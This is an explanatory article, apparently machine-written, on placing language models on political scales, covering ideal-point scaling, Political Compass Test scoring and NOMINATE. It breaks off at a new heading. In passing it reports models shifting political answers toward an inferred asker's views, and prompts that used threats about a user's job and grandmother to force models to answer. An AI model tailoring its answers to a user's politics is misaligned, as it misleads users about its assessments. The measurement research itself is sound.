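# Measuring the political position of language models with ideal-point scaling

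## What it means to place a language model on a political scale

Ideal-point scaling is a family of statistical methods that place people on a political scale based on the pattern of their choices. Political scientists first used it to compare members of the US Congress by their recorded votes, then extended it to judges and voters. Since 2025, some researchers have also applied it to language models. They give a model the same bills, court cases and survey questions, add its answers to the human ones, and estimate the model's position on the scale.

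A language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. The prompt may contain only a question or also include instructions, such as to answer in one word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers build a model in stages. They first pre-train it on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then adapt the base model to its use through post-training, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of output that people prefer. Users usually interact with a larger system rather than directly with a model such as GPT-5. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

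Post-training seems to move language models toward Democratic positions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested three models before and after post-training on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a survey of 60,000 US voters. On the 2022 questions, two of the base models were near the middle of the electorate and the third already leaned Democratic. After post-training, all three were close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats. The shifts ranged from 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Three model families are a small sample, but all three moved in the same direction on both the 2022 and 2024 questions.

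A model may also decline to answer, which researchers call a refusal. Refusals can be very common on political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) put 48 real Swiss referendums to nine leading models, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer on 98% of the referendums in the main version of the test.

People want to know where models stand politically because so many others consult them. Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information run from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Governments are also interested as buyers. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House asks that the models federal agencies procure be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".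 The underlying worry is that models influence opinion. A position on a scale describes only a model's answers, and the evidence on how those answers affect readers is mixed. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider policy proposals, most of them after a three-minute chat with a model. Telling the model to argue one side raised its persuasive effect by more than ten percentage points. Models without that instruction had no detectable effect on opinion, whatever their own measured lean.

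### The spatial idea

Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, explain the idea with a defence budget. A legislator who most wants to spend $300 billion likes $250 billion less and $200 billion less still, and likes $500 billion less than $400 billion. The preferred amount is the legislator's ideal point, and the appeal of any proposal falls with its distance from that point. A choice between $299 billion and $301 billion is close to a coin toss, but the legislator will almost certainly choose $300 billion over $200 billion. They also imagine a dovish niece who offers the legislator dinner and the opera in exchange for a vote that will not change the outcome. Spatial models call such a vote an error, even though the legislator had a reason for it, because that reason is unrelated to the legislator's position.

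Positions on a budget can be measured in dollars. Most political disputes have no such unit, so the analyst has to infer positions from yes-or-no answers alone. An example with five imaginary legislators and four votes is enough to show how.

| Legislator | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Vote 4 | Disagreements with Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | yes | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Birch | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
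| Cole | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Dunn | no | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Ellis | no | yes | no | yes | 4 |

A reader can put these five legislators in order without reading the bills. Ash and Ellis disagree on every vote, so they belong at opposite ends. Birch differs from Ash once and from Ellis three times, Cole differs from each of them twice, and Dunn is closer to Ellis. This gives the order Ash, Birch, Cole, Dunn, Ellis. Each vote then splits the line at one point, with every yes on one side and every no on the other. The yes side is Ash's end on votes 1 and 3 and Ellis's end on votes 2 and 4, so a yes does not by itself show where a legislator belongs on the line.

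The order fits the table equally well in reverse, so an outside fact, such as that Ash is a well-known socialist, is needed to tell which end is left and which is right. The table also gives only an order, not distances. Scaling methods get distances by using far more votes and a formula in which the probability of a yes vote changes gradually with position.

A language model can be added as a sixth row. If it answers no, no, yes, no, it has the same position as Birch. If it answers yes to both vote 1 and vote 4, it fits nowhere on the line, because only Ash's end supported vote 1 and only Ellis's end supported vote 4. An analyst can treat one such answer as an error, but if many respondents break the pattern in the same way, the analyst probably needs a second dimension. Everson and colleagues give the example of the Southern Democrats of the New Deal, who voted for liberal economic measures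 and against anti-lynching laws. A single left-right score would have put them somewhere in the middle and hidden both positions.

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal turned this reasoning into NOMINATE, a procedure that has been used to score every member of Congress since 1789. Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, compares them in *About the project* to a road map on which nearby legislators have similar voting records. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, later set out a Bayesian alternative that works for a legislature of any size, so it can also be used to scale a court of nine judges. The scores are the parameters of a probability model, chosen to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. They don't directly measure anyone's beliefs, and Everson and colleagues insist that they are "not 'true values'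 of anything real".

### Fixed scoring and learned scoring

Most published claims about the politics of language models come from a simpler tool, the questionnaire with fixed scoring. The best known is the Political Compass Test (PCT), which has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate using weights that its publisher keeps secret, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) notes. A questionnaire like this needs only one respondent, because what agreement with each statement reveals and where zero lies were decided in advance and are the same for everyone.

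Scaling estimates those things from the respondents' answers. In the table above, vote 1 separates Ash from everyone else, which nobody had to specify beforehand. An item on which everyone agrees gives no information about position, so it drops out of the result; NOMINATE leaves out roll calls with a minority smaller than 2.5%. A fixed questionnaire would still count such an item, and a respondent could collect points toward one corner of the compass for a view that nearly everybody holds.

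Ideal-point scaling depends on the group of voters used to fit the scale. It estimates how votes on each bill relate to the political positions of members of Congress, but a language model may sort the same bills by some other feature, such as how agreeable the title sounds. Even then, the method will assign the model a position. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) objects that the PCT and similar tests rely on multiple-choice questions, which cover a narrow slice of how people use a chatbot. The same objection applies to scaling, because a one-word vote on a bill is no closer to ordinary use than ticking a response to a statement.

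### Position, slant and bias

Computer scientists mostly call what they measure political bias, a term political scientists avoid. Aldahoul and colleagues explain that in statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth. In politics, it becomes the gap between a respondent and neutrality, but there is no agreed definition of political neutrality to measure from. Political scientists prefer to describe a respondent's position, which is where their answers fall relative to other respondents' and implies nothing about belief or intent.

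The table shows that the middle of a scale depends on who is being scaled, so it can't be treated as politically neutral. Suppose Ash's end is the left and Cole is in the centre of the five members. If Ash and Birch are replaced by two newcomers who vote like Ellis, Cole becomes the most left-wing member of the chamber without changing any votes. Something similar happens to real models when the comparison group changes. Aldahoul and colleagues placed their models among members of Congress, and on the main partisan dimension the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. Compared with voters in the CES, every model was on the Democratic side.

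The companies that make the models do speak of bias, but OpenAI and Anthropic each state the standard they judge it against. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and sets objectivity as the standard. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a different one, that the model should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis. The political scientists' objection therefore applies to claims of bias that name no standard. "Slant" is a useful word for the more careful claim that a model leans systematically relative to a stated reference point. A model can have a slant relative to the median US voter but none relative to the median member of Congress.

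### A position that depends on the prompt

Placing a legislator at a single point is a reasonable simplification because legislators behave as if they had one. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, found that positions in the modern era are very stable, and that voting patterns in Congress since the Second World War have changed almost entirely because new members replaced old ones. Members have good reasons to keep their positions. Their votes help decide whether bills become law, opponents can quote those votes at the next election, and parties expect loyalty. Aldahoul and colleagues also point to the discomfort people feel at holding conflicting views.

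None of this applies to a language model, whose answer to a question about a bill changes no law and cannot lose it a seat. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that any consistency it shows is a by-product of its training data, learned parameters and post-training. They therefore define a model's ideology by behaviour alone, as a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions that an analyst can locate in the same space as human ones. In their view, a model has a "family of conditional response distributions" rather than one hidden ideology to be estimated. Each combination of role, instructions and settings has its own set of probabilities over the possible answers, and an experiment samples from one of these distributions.

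The prompts make the choice of member clear. Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to pretend to be a US voter, a Supreme Court judge or a member of the House of Representatives. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which scales models on votes in the United Nations General Assembly, instead told them not to assume that they represent any country or group. Both are legitimate experiments, but they may place the same model at different positions.

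The evidence is mixed on how much a model's political position depends on the role it is asked to play. In the exercises of Aldahoul and colleagues, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on congressional votes and among the most liberal on the voter survey. Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. The role differed between the two exercises, but so did the questions, the human comparison group and the statistical method. When the researchers kept the survey questions but dropped the instruction to pretend, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers. Dropping the instruction therefore fell far short of reversing the answers, which suggests that the questions affected the models' positions more than the role did. The figure covers only the 33 models that answered at least half the questions under every wording.

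A model's answers can also shift when no one has assigned it a role. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six leading models shifted their answers several times as far for an asker who seemed right-wing as for one who seemed left-wing. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 users ask ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that further training on politically neutral text moved models' scores no differently from training on political text. They point out that reading a page of mathematical formulae does not change a person's views on the test's questions.

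Under the behavioural definition, a model's pattern of answers is "relatively stable" but also depends heavily on the prompt. Both can be true if a model's position varies less between prompts than it differs from the positions of other models, or of the people on the scale. The definition relies on this assumption, and if it is false, a single score for the model mostly reflects the prompt.

A comparison between scaling and a questionnaire depends on how each handles a few choices. One is how many dimensions the method allows, and whether the data or the designer determined that number. Another is how the scale is anchored, so that its left and right are fixed and a score means the same for a model as for a senator. The choice of items also matters. Barmettler's models agreed most with the parties of the left on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and most with centrist parties on the referendums.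 *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tries to avoid selection by the designer by including every motion put to a vote in a given period. The comparison also depends on whether the result holds with a new wording, another language or the next version of the model. It is unclear whether any point on the scale would satisfy a request for a neutral model, or whether neutrality lies in how a model treats arguments, which voting patterns don't record.

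## How questionnaire tests score a model

The Political Compass Test (PCT) has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". Each statement has four possible answers, none of them neutral. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points, and the points add up to two coordinates, one economic and one social, which run from −10 to +10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, while positive numbers mean right and authoritarian. To test a language model, researchers typically send it one statement at a time with the four answers, then match each reply to one of those answers.

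### Recovering the hidden weights

The points for each answer are secret, but anyone can fill in the test and see the resulting coordinates. *Navigating the digital spectrum* inferred the points from the coordinates of 372 randomly completed tests. A scoring model fitted to 322 of the results predicted the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. A few hundred attempts were enough because the score is a sum in which each answer's contribution doesn't depend on the other answers.

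| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average gap between the two extreme answers, in points | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| Statements on which agreeing pushes one way / the other | 9 / 9 | 31 / 12 |
| Typical spread of scores from random guessing, in points | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Each statement counts toward at most one axis. Only one, that a genuine free market requires limits on multinationals that create monopolies, counts toward neither. The team confirmed on the website that all four answers to it give the same coordinates. The statement that astrology accurately explains many things does count, and switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by at least a third of a point.

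Each economic statement carries more weight because there are fewer of them. The 18 economic statements count for 1.11 points each and the 43 social statements for 0.47, so each set adds up to about 20 points, the full length of an axis. A single economic answer therefore moves its score more than twice as far as a social one, and chance has a larger effect on the economic score.

In the reconstruction, a respondent that ignores the statements and guesses at random scores (0, 0) on average, so a model near the centre may have expressed no political position. Always choosing the first option gives about (0, +4.36), which looks like a marked authoritarian lean. The economic score stays at zero because agreeing moves it left on half of the statements and right on the other half. On the social axis, 31 statements push one way and 12 the other, so 19 are not offset. Each of these adds about half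 of 0.47 points, for a total close to the reported 4.36.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* lists "strongly disagree" as the first option, but the positive sign fits "strongly agree" better. Agreeing is the authoritarian answer to the test's statements on racial superiority and "an eye for an eye". When the team told models to accept each statement's premise, the models agreed more with several statements, and all 12 model variants moved in the authoritarian direction. If agreeing is the authoritarian answer to the 31 statements, a model that strongly disagrees with every statement scores about −4.36 and looks libertarian.

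### Who decided where zero is

The political journalist Wayne Brittenden created the test's website, which launched in December 2000, according to the Wikipedia article *The Political Compass*. The test's makers chose the weights and the zero point. On its website, The Political Compass describes the test as "applicable to all democracies" but does not name a population whose average score is (0, 0).

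At zero, the positive and negative contributions cancel out. A real public's position depends on which statements the makers included. Adding more statements like the one on racial superiority, which most people reject, would push a whole country toward the libertarian end without anyone changing their mind. The statements have also hardly changed since 2001, so some may concern disputes settled since then, and newer disputes are missing.

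A questionnaire can have a better-defined zero than the PCT, whose scores do not show where a respondent stands relative to the average voter. Pew Research Center (2012) offered US readers a 12-question quiz and weighted each question by how strongly its answers correlated with party identification in a survey of voters that spring. It centred the scale on the average registered voter in 2012, so a score left of zero means the respondent is to the left of that average.

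### The left-libertarian findings

Researchers began giving these tests to ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, used the PCT and two European voting-advice questionnaires, collecting 630 answers in all, including repeats. ChatGPT came out as left-libertarian on the PCT. The result was the same when they repeated the test, reversed the order of the statements, negated them, worded them more formally or translated them.

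A year later, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) extended this to 24 chat models and 11 political tests. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 runs. The average PCT score was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other tests also put the models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist. Five base models did not show the same lean, but 42% of their replies were unusable, so Rozado treats that result as inconclusive.

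Rozado tested statistically whether the models' average scores differed from zero, which the analysis treats as politically neutral. On the PCT they clearly did, but this shows only that the models scored to the left of the zero point that the test's makers chose.

### What happens without a forced choice

Chat models often avoid taking sides, so researchers usually add an instruction to pick an answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, 10 of which forced a choice. They also ran experiments to test how forcing a choice affects the answers.

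The researchers first gave ten models the statements from the Political Compass Test and the four possible answers, without telling them to choose one. Four models, including both versions of GPT-4, gave no valid answers, and the highest share of valid answers from any model was 75.8%. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. A balanced answer is a reasonable response to a political statement, but the test cannot record it.

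The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model answered every statement under all four instructions. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers, and the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added threats. A study that forces answers therefore measures only the models that answer, and its results partly reflect the instructions it used to force them.

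Small changes in wording also changed the scores. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model for their opinion in ten equivalent ways. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" a statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Both models moved by about three points between wordings, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT's 2020 chart, but they stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten.

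This seems to conflict with Rozado's finding that scores typically varied by only about 7% between repeats. The difference probably comes from how each study varied the wording. Rozado picked a new wording at random for every statement, so the effects largely averaged out within a single test. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for all 62 statements, so its effect accumulated, and repeating the test with the same wording would not reveal it.

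The last experiment dropped the multiple-choice format. The two models had to write something like a blog post that took a clear stance on each statement, and GPT-4 classified the stance. GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. Every switch was from agreeing in the multiple-choice test to disagreeing in the open-ended one.

Röttger and colleagues report that the open-ended answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. The reconstructed scoring suggests a simpler explanation for the libertarian shift. If agreement is the authoritarian answer on 31 of the 43 social statements, a model that agrees less often will look more libertarian. If 13 answers changed from agreement to disagreement at random, about 9 of the changes would be libertarian. The published percentages correspond to 9 of 13 for Mistral and 11 of 13 for GPT-3.5. The economic statements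 are balanced, so this does not explain the shift to the right. However, that shift is based on only 4 of 6 changed answers for one model and 7 of 10 for the other.

The models in these experiments are long out of date, but later work has mostly confirmed both the lean and the instability. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found both models left-libertarian on the PCT. The larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* also leaned that way when the team averaged over 300 prompt configurations. Kamal and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt affected scores on both the PCT and 8 Values, a similar online test. Technical settings, such as the randomness of the model's word choice, hardly affected PCT scores.

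### Comparing models with parties

Voting-advice questionnaires such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, the Netherlands' StemWijzer and Switzerland's Smartvote avoid some of the PCT's problems by comparing the user with real parties. In the Wahl-O-Mat, users agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 policy statements. The program compares their answers with each party's positions and reports a percentage of agreement with each party, which needs no zero point.

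In Hartmann and colleagues' test, ChatGPT matched the German Greens most closely, at 72.4%, followed by the Socialists at 67.1%. The Nationalists came last at 38.2%. These percentages are consistent with a rule that gives two points for the same answer, one point when only one side is neutral, and none for opposite answers. Under that rule, the Greens scored 55 out of a possible 76 points.

The percentages are harder to compare with voters' choices. Hartmann and colleagues divided each party's score by the sum of all six scores and treated the result as the probability that ChatGPT would vote for that party. By this method, ChatGPT supported the Socialists 13.7 percentage points more than German voters did in 2021. But a respondent who matched all six parties equally would have a one-in-six chance of voting for each, about 11 points above the Socialists' actual vote share, so most of the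 gap comes from the conversion and the party's small vote.

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the Wahl-O-Mat for a more recent German election and again found that models, especially larger ones, matched left-leaning parties best. The language of the prompt also changed the results.

Even when a test matches users with parties, its designers still choose and word the statements. In a thesis on these questionnaires, Bruinsma found that rewording a statement from positive to negative changed both users' answers and their match with parties, and concluded that the design "cannot be neutral". The choice of statements may matter even more, since Barmettler's models matched the left on a Swiss questionnaire of this kind and the centre on referendums.

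### A measure built from survey research

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the PCT's makers have published little about how they developed the statements or whom they tested them on. Faulborn and colleagues built a measure from political items in the World Values Survey, an international survey that researchers have used for decades, and also applied it to the PCT's statements.

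The researchers took 89 statements from two sources. Two of the researchers labelled each statement as left or right, and as economic or cultural. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase and a politically opposite version of each. Combining the three versions with ten ways of asking gave 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, giving 88,110 answers. Most answers were free text, which a trained classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

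The score starts with the left-wing statements. The share the model disagrees with is subtracted from the share it agrees with, and neutral answers count in the total. The same calculation for the right-wing statements gives a second number. The overall score is

(right − left) / 2

and runs from −1, fully left, to +1, fully right. If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its left number is 0.4. If it does the reverse on right-wing statements, its right number is −0.4, and its score is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both sides and a score of zero. On the PCT's social axis, the same habit produces a large lean.

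No model scored clearly on the right, and post-training moved all three open model families to the left. GPT-4 scored close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, more so on the PCT statements than on the survey items. The Mistral models also scored further left on cultural questions when tested with the PCT statements. Because Faulborn and colleagues scored both sets of items with the same formula, these differences come from the statements, not from the PCT's hidden weights.

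Calling this an exaggeration by the PCT assumes that the survey items are accurate. Their documentation is a good reason to trust them more, but a score of zero still means only that a model agrees equally with the left-wing and right-wing statements. Milder left-wing statements would attract more agreement and shift the score to the left. The two sets also rank the models fairly similarly, with rank correlations of 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. This means they put roughly 80% of model pairs in the same order on cultural questions and 86% on economic ones.

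### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests take little effort to run because each answer is short and easy to score. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million Political Compass Test answers from seven models playing 200,000 invented characters. They argue that open-ended answers would have made an experiment of that size impractical.

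The tests are also easy to repeat. The television producer Maxim Lott runs Tracking AI, a website that gives the PCT to chatbots every day, and argues that questions unchanged for decades make it easy to compare results over time. That works for following one model under one prompt, although the site can miss a change because it scores a chatbot's most recent earlier answer if the chatbot refuses a question ten times.

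The best argument for these tests is that they tend to agree on direction. Agreement among Rozado's online tests is limited evidence, because they all asked the models to pick from set answers. The Wahl-O-Mat results, which compare models with parties, and the free-text answers that Faulborn and colleagues collected using different questions are more independent. Both also show a lean to the left, so the PCT's scoring alone is unlikely to have produced the early findings.

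The size of the lean is much less certain. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting of the test, and a three-point shift between equivalent wordings supports that advice. Even a stable PCT score would not show how far a model is from a country's voters unless a representative sample of them had also taken the test.

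## How scaling methods turn votes into positions

To estimate each item's weight from the votes, a scaling method needs a formula that links a person's position to their chance of voting yes. Political scientists derive this formula by assuming that a voter prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to their own position.

### From distance to a probability

Suppose a legislature votes on a spending freeze. On a left-right scale, a yes moves policy to 2 and a no leaves it at −1. Each legislator has an ideal point, θ, and their loss from an outcome is the square of its distance from θ. A legislator at 0 is two units from the freeze and one unit from the status quo. The losses are 4 and 1, so this legislator prefers the status quo. A legislator at 0.5 is 1.5 units from both outcomes and has no preference.

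Positions don't settle every vote, so the derivation adds a random error to the appeal of each outcome. The error covers everything else that might sway a legislator, such as the niece's dinner and opera. Call the yes outcome ζ, the no outcome ψ and the size of the error σ. The net appeal of a yes is then

[(θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)²] / σ = [2(ζ − ψ)θ − (ζ² − ψ²)] / σ

The θ² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in θ. Writing β for 2(ζ − ψ)/σ and α for (ζ² − ψ²)/σ gives

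Pr(yes) = logistic(βθ − α)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, such as 0 into 50%, 1 into 73%, −1 into 27% and 3 into 95%. If σ is 3, the spending freeze has β = 2 and α = 1, so a legislator at 0 votes yes 27% of the time and a legislator at 2 votes yes 95% of the time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gets the logistic curve by assuming that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Clinton and colleagues mainly used normal errors, which give a very similar S-shaped curve. Either way, the formula matches one that psychologists had long used to score exams. In exam scoring, θ is a student's ability, α reflects how hard a question is, and β is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

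In politics, β, the item's discrimination, is positive if yes is the right-wing answer and negative if yes is the left-wing answer. A β near zero means that the voter's position hardly affects the vote. The ratio α/β is the cutpoint, the position at which yes and no are equally likely. *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* (Clinton and Jackman, 2009) shows that it equals (ζ + ψ)/2, the midpoint between the two outcomes. For the spending freeze, the cutpoint is 0.5.

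We can estimate α and β from the votes, but not the outcomes behind them. For example, a bill to rename an airport, with outcomes at −0.15 and 0.15 and an error of 3, has a β of 0.2. Outcomes ten times as far apart with ten times the error would produce the same votes. A low β can therefore mean that a bill changes little on the left-right scale, or that legislators decide it mostly on other grounds.

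### Three answers worked by hand

Suppose the analyst already knows α and β for three bills, and yes is the conservative answer on all three. A respondent supports the tax cut and the bill renaming the airport but opposes the spending freeze.

| Item | β | α | Cutpoint | Answer | Chance of a yes at θ = 0 | Pull on the estimate at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | yes | 0.73 | +0.54 |
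| Spending freeze | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.27 | −0.54 |
| Airport renaming | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.50 | +0.10 |

Counting the three answers equally makes this respondent two-thirds conservative. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the three answers most probable together. At θ = 0, their joint probability is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.50, or about 0.267. It falls to 0.141 at θ = 1 and 0.115 at θ = −1, so the estimate is near 0.

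We can find the exact estimate from the last column of the table. Each response pulls the estimate by β times the gap between the actual answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the predicted chance of a yes. At θ = 0, the pulls from the tax cut and the spending freeze cancel out, leaving only a weak pull to the right from the airport bill. As θ rises, the yes on the tax cut becomes less surprising and pulls less to the right, while the no on the freeze becomes more surprising and pulls more to the left. The three pulls balance at about θ = 0.06.

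The airport bill barely affects the estimate because its β is a tenth of the others'. In a logistic model with known item parameters, the estimate depends on the answers only through a weighted sum, in which each yes adds that bill's β. This respondent scores 2.2 out of a possible 4.2, or 52%. If the respondent had answered no on the airport bill, the estimate would have been −0.06, still almost at the centre.

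Three answers also leave the position very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.8, so any position between roughly −1.5 and 1.6 is compatible with them. The airport bill supplies less than 1% of the information the answers give about the position. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take nearly 130 items as informative as the tax cut.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for a respondent who answers yes to all three, because the joint probability keeps rising as θ moves right. Clinton and Jackman note the same problem for real legislators with extreme voting records. A Bayesian analysis avoids this problem by adding a prior, an assumption about which positions are plausible before seeing any votes. With a standard normal prior, which puts about 95% of respondents between −2 and 2, the original answers give a most probable position of 0.04. Changing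 the airport answer moves it to −0.04, while changing the spending-freeze answer moves it to 0.86.

### Estimating positions and items together

Nobody knows α and β in advance. The 105th US Senate had 100 members and held 534 non-unanimous votes. Fitting a single left-right scale to it means estimating 100 positions and an α and a β for each vote, or 1,168 unknowns, from about 53,000 votes by individual senators.

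The computer starts from a rough guess of the legislators' positions and alternates between two steps. It first estimates α and β for each bill with an ordinary regression of the bill's votes on those positions. It then uses these values of α and β to estimate each legislator's position with another regression, and repeats both steps. Bills that divide legislators in the same way as many other bills get a large β and so count for more in placing the legislators.

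Clinton and colleagues use a version of this procedure in which each round draws plausible values at random instead of picking the single best ones. Thousands of rounds show how much the positions could vary. They also give the probability that a senator holds a particular rank. In the 106th Senate, Susan Collins had a 98% probability of being the 50th senator from the left. The 33rd senator, whose vote can decide whether Congress overrides a liberal president's veto, could have been any of 22 people, none with a probability above 12%. The 33rd senator's position on the scale was still fairly certain.

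The analyst has to fix the scale's direction, zero and unit, because the votes don't determine them. The formula also assumes that legislators vote independently of one another once their positions are taken into account. Party pressure breaks this assumption, and Clinton and colleagues warn that it can make the parties look further apart than their members' own preferences are. Language models from the same developer probably share quirks, so treating them as independent respondents may make the results look more certain than they are.

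### Four methods compared

NOMINATE and Bayesian item response theory (IRT) models both assume a spatial model of voting. Principal component analysis and agreement scores are simpler ways to summarise the same table of votes.

| Method | Takes in | Assumes | Returns | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMINATE | Yes-or-no votes, without the most lopsided ones | An outcome's appeal falls along a bell curve | Positions between −1 and 1, and a cutpoint for each vote | Standard errors from simulated votes |
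| Bayesian IRT | Yes-or-no votes, and priors | Loss grows with squared distance | Positions, and α and β for each item | A range of plausible values for every quantity |
| Principal components | Correlations between respondents' votes | Votes change in a straight line with position | Positions, with arbitrary direction and unit | None built in |
| Agreement scores | Two respondents' answers | Every item counts equally | The share of matching answers | None built in |

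An agreement score can be calculated without a theory of voting. Of the five imaginary legislators, Birch and Cole gave the same answer on three of four votes, so their score is 75%. Voting-advice questionnaires calculate their percentages in much the same way. A match on the airport counts as much as a match on the spending freeze, and the score compares two respondents without placing either on a scale. Multidimensional scaling is the further step that produces positions, by drawing a map on which respondents who agree often are close together.

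Principal components analysis does produce positions. In the version Clinton and colleagues describe, the analyst subtracts each legislator's and each roll call's average from the table of votes, then calculates the correlation between every pair of legislators' votes. The positions are the set of numbers that best accounts for those correlations. The calculation is fast, and both NOMINATE and the Bayesian method use something like it for their starting guess. However, it relates positions to votes with a straight line, which separates legislators at the extremes less well than an S-shaped curve.

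NOMINATE treats distance differently from the derivation above. With squared loss, the further right legislators are, the more they care about the difference between two outcomes, so their votes become almost certain. With NOMINATE's bell curve, two outcomes far from a legislator both have almost no appeal, so the legislator barely prefers one to the other. Clinton and Jackman think this helps NOMINATE reduce the effect of odd votes.

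The two methods usually produce similar positions. Clinton and colleagues applied both to the 106th House, and the two sets of positions correlated at 0.996. The Bayesian model correctly classified 89.9% of the individual votes. It used 1,073 roll calls, compared with 871 for NOMINATE, because it could include lopsided votes. The extra roll calls helped separate the most liberal Democrats from one another.

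The methods differ most near the edge of the human range, where some language models landed in the voter survey of Aldahoul and colleagues. Clinton and Jackman show how hard such respondents are to place with the example of Barack Obama, whom the magazine *National Journal* named the most liberal senator of 2007 based on 99 key votes. Obama was running for president and had missed a third of them. In the Bayesian model, loosening the prior on the items moved him from −1.37 to −1.84, about half a standard deviation of the whole Senate. His chance of being the most liberal senator rose from 11% to 23%, but Bernie Sanders had a higher chance under every prior. John McCain missed even more votes, but his record was less extreme and his rank barely changed across the priors.

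The same votes also caused problems for NOMINATE. It put 15 senators exactly at the ends of its scale, which runs from −1 to 1, including Obama and seven others tied at −1. It placed Debbie Stabenow at −0.91 with a standard error of 1.01, about half the length of the scale. A language model that gives consistently left-wing answers and refuses a third of the questions is hard to place for the same reason, so a study of such a model should report how much the model's estimated position depends on the prior.

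A prior can also include outside information. When Clinton and Jackman added each senator's party and their state's 2004 vote to the prior, the estimates became more precise, especially for senators who had cast few votes. A language model has no party or home state, so its estimated position depends more on its answers.

To estimate standard errors, NOMINATE currently simulates new votes from the fitted model many times and re-estimates the positions each time, which is slow for large tables. The newer Gumbel-error method of Seo and colleagues is faster because it calculates standard errors directly. In their tests, the results closely matched those from simulation.

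### Abstention as a middle answer

Clinton and Jackman treat an abstention as missing data, as if the legislator had never faced the vote. They acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful for presidential candidates, because the Senate may schedule different bills when the candidates are away. An abstention can also be a mild objection, as it often is in the United Nations General Assembly.

An ordinal version of the model places abstention between yes and no. Each item keeps one β but gets two values of α, one for the step from no to abstaining and one for the step from abstaining to yes. Suppose β is 2 and the two α values are −1 and 1. A respondent at θ = 0 then has a 73% chance of at least abstaining and a 27% chance of voting yes, so the chance of abstaining is 46% and the chance of voting no is 27%.

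Treating abstention as a middle response between yes and no uses more of the data, but it assumes that people abstain because they are near the middle on that item. It would pull a respondent who abstains on principle, whatever the proposal, toward the centre of the scale.

### When both ends vote no

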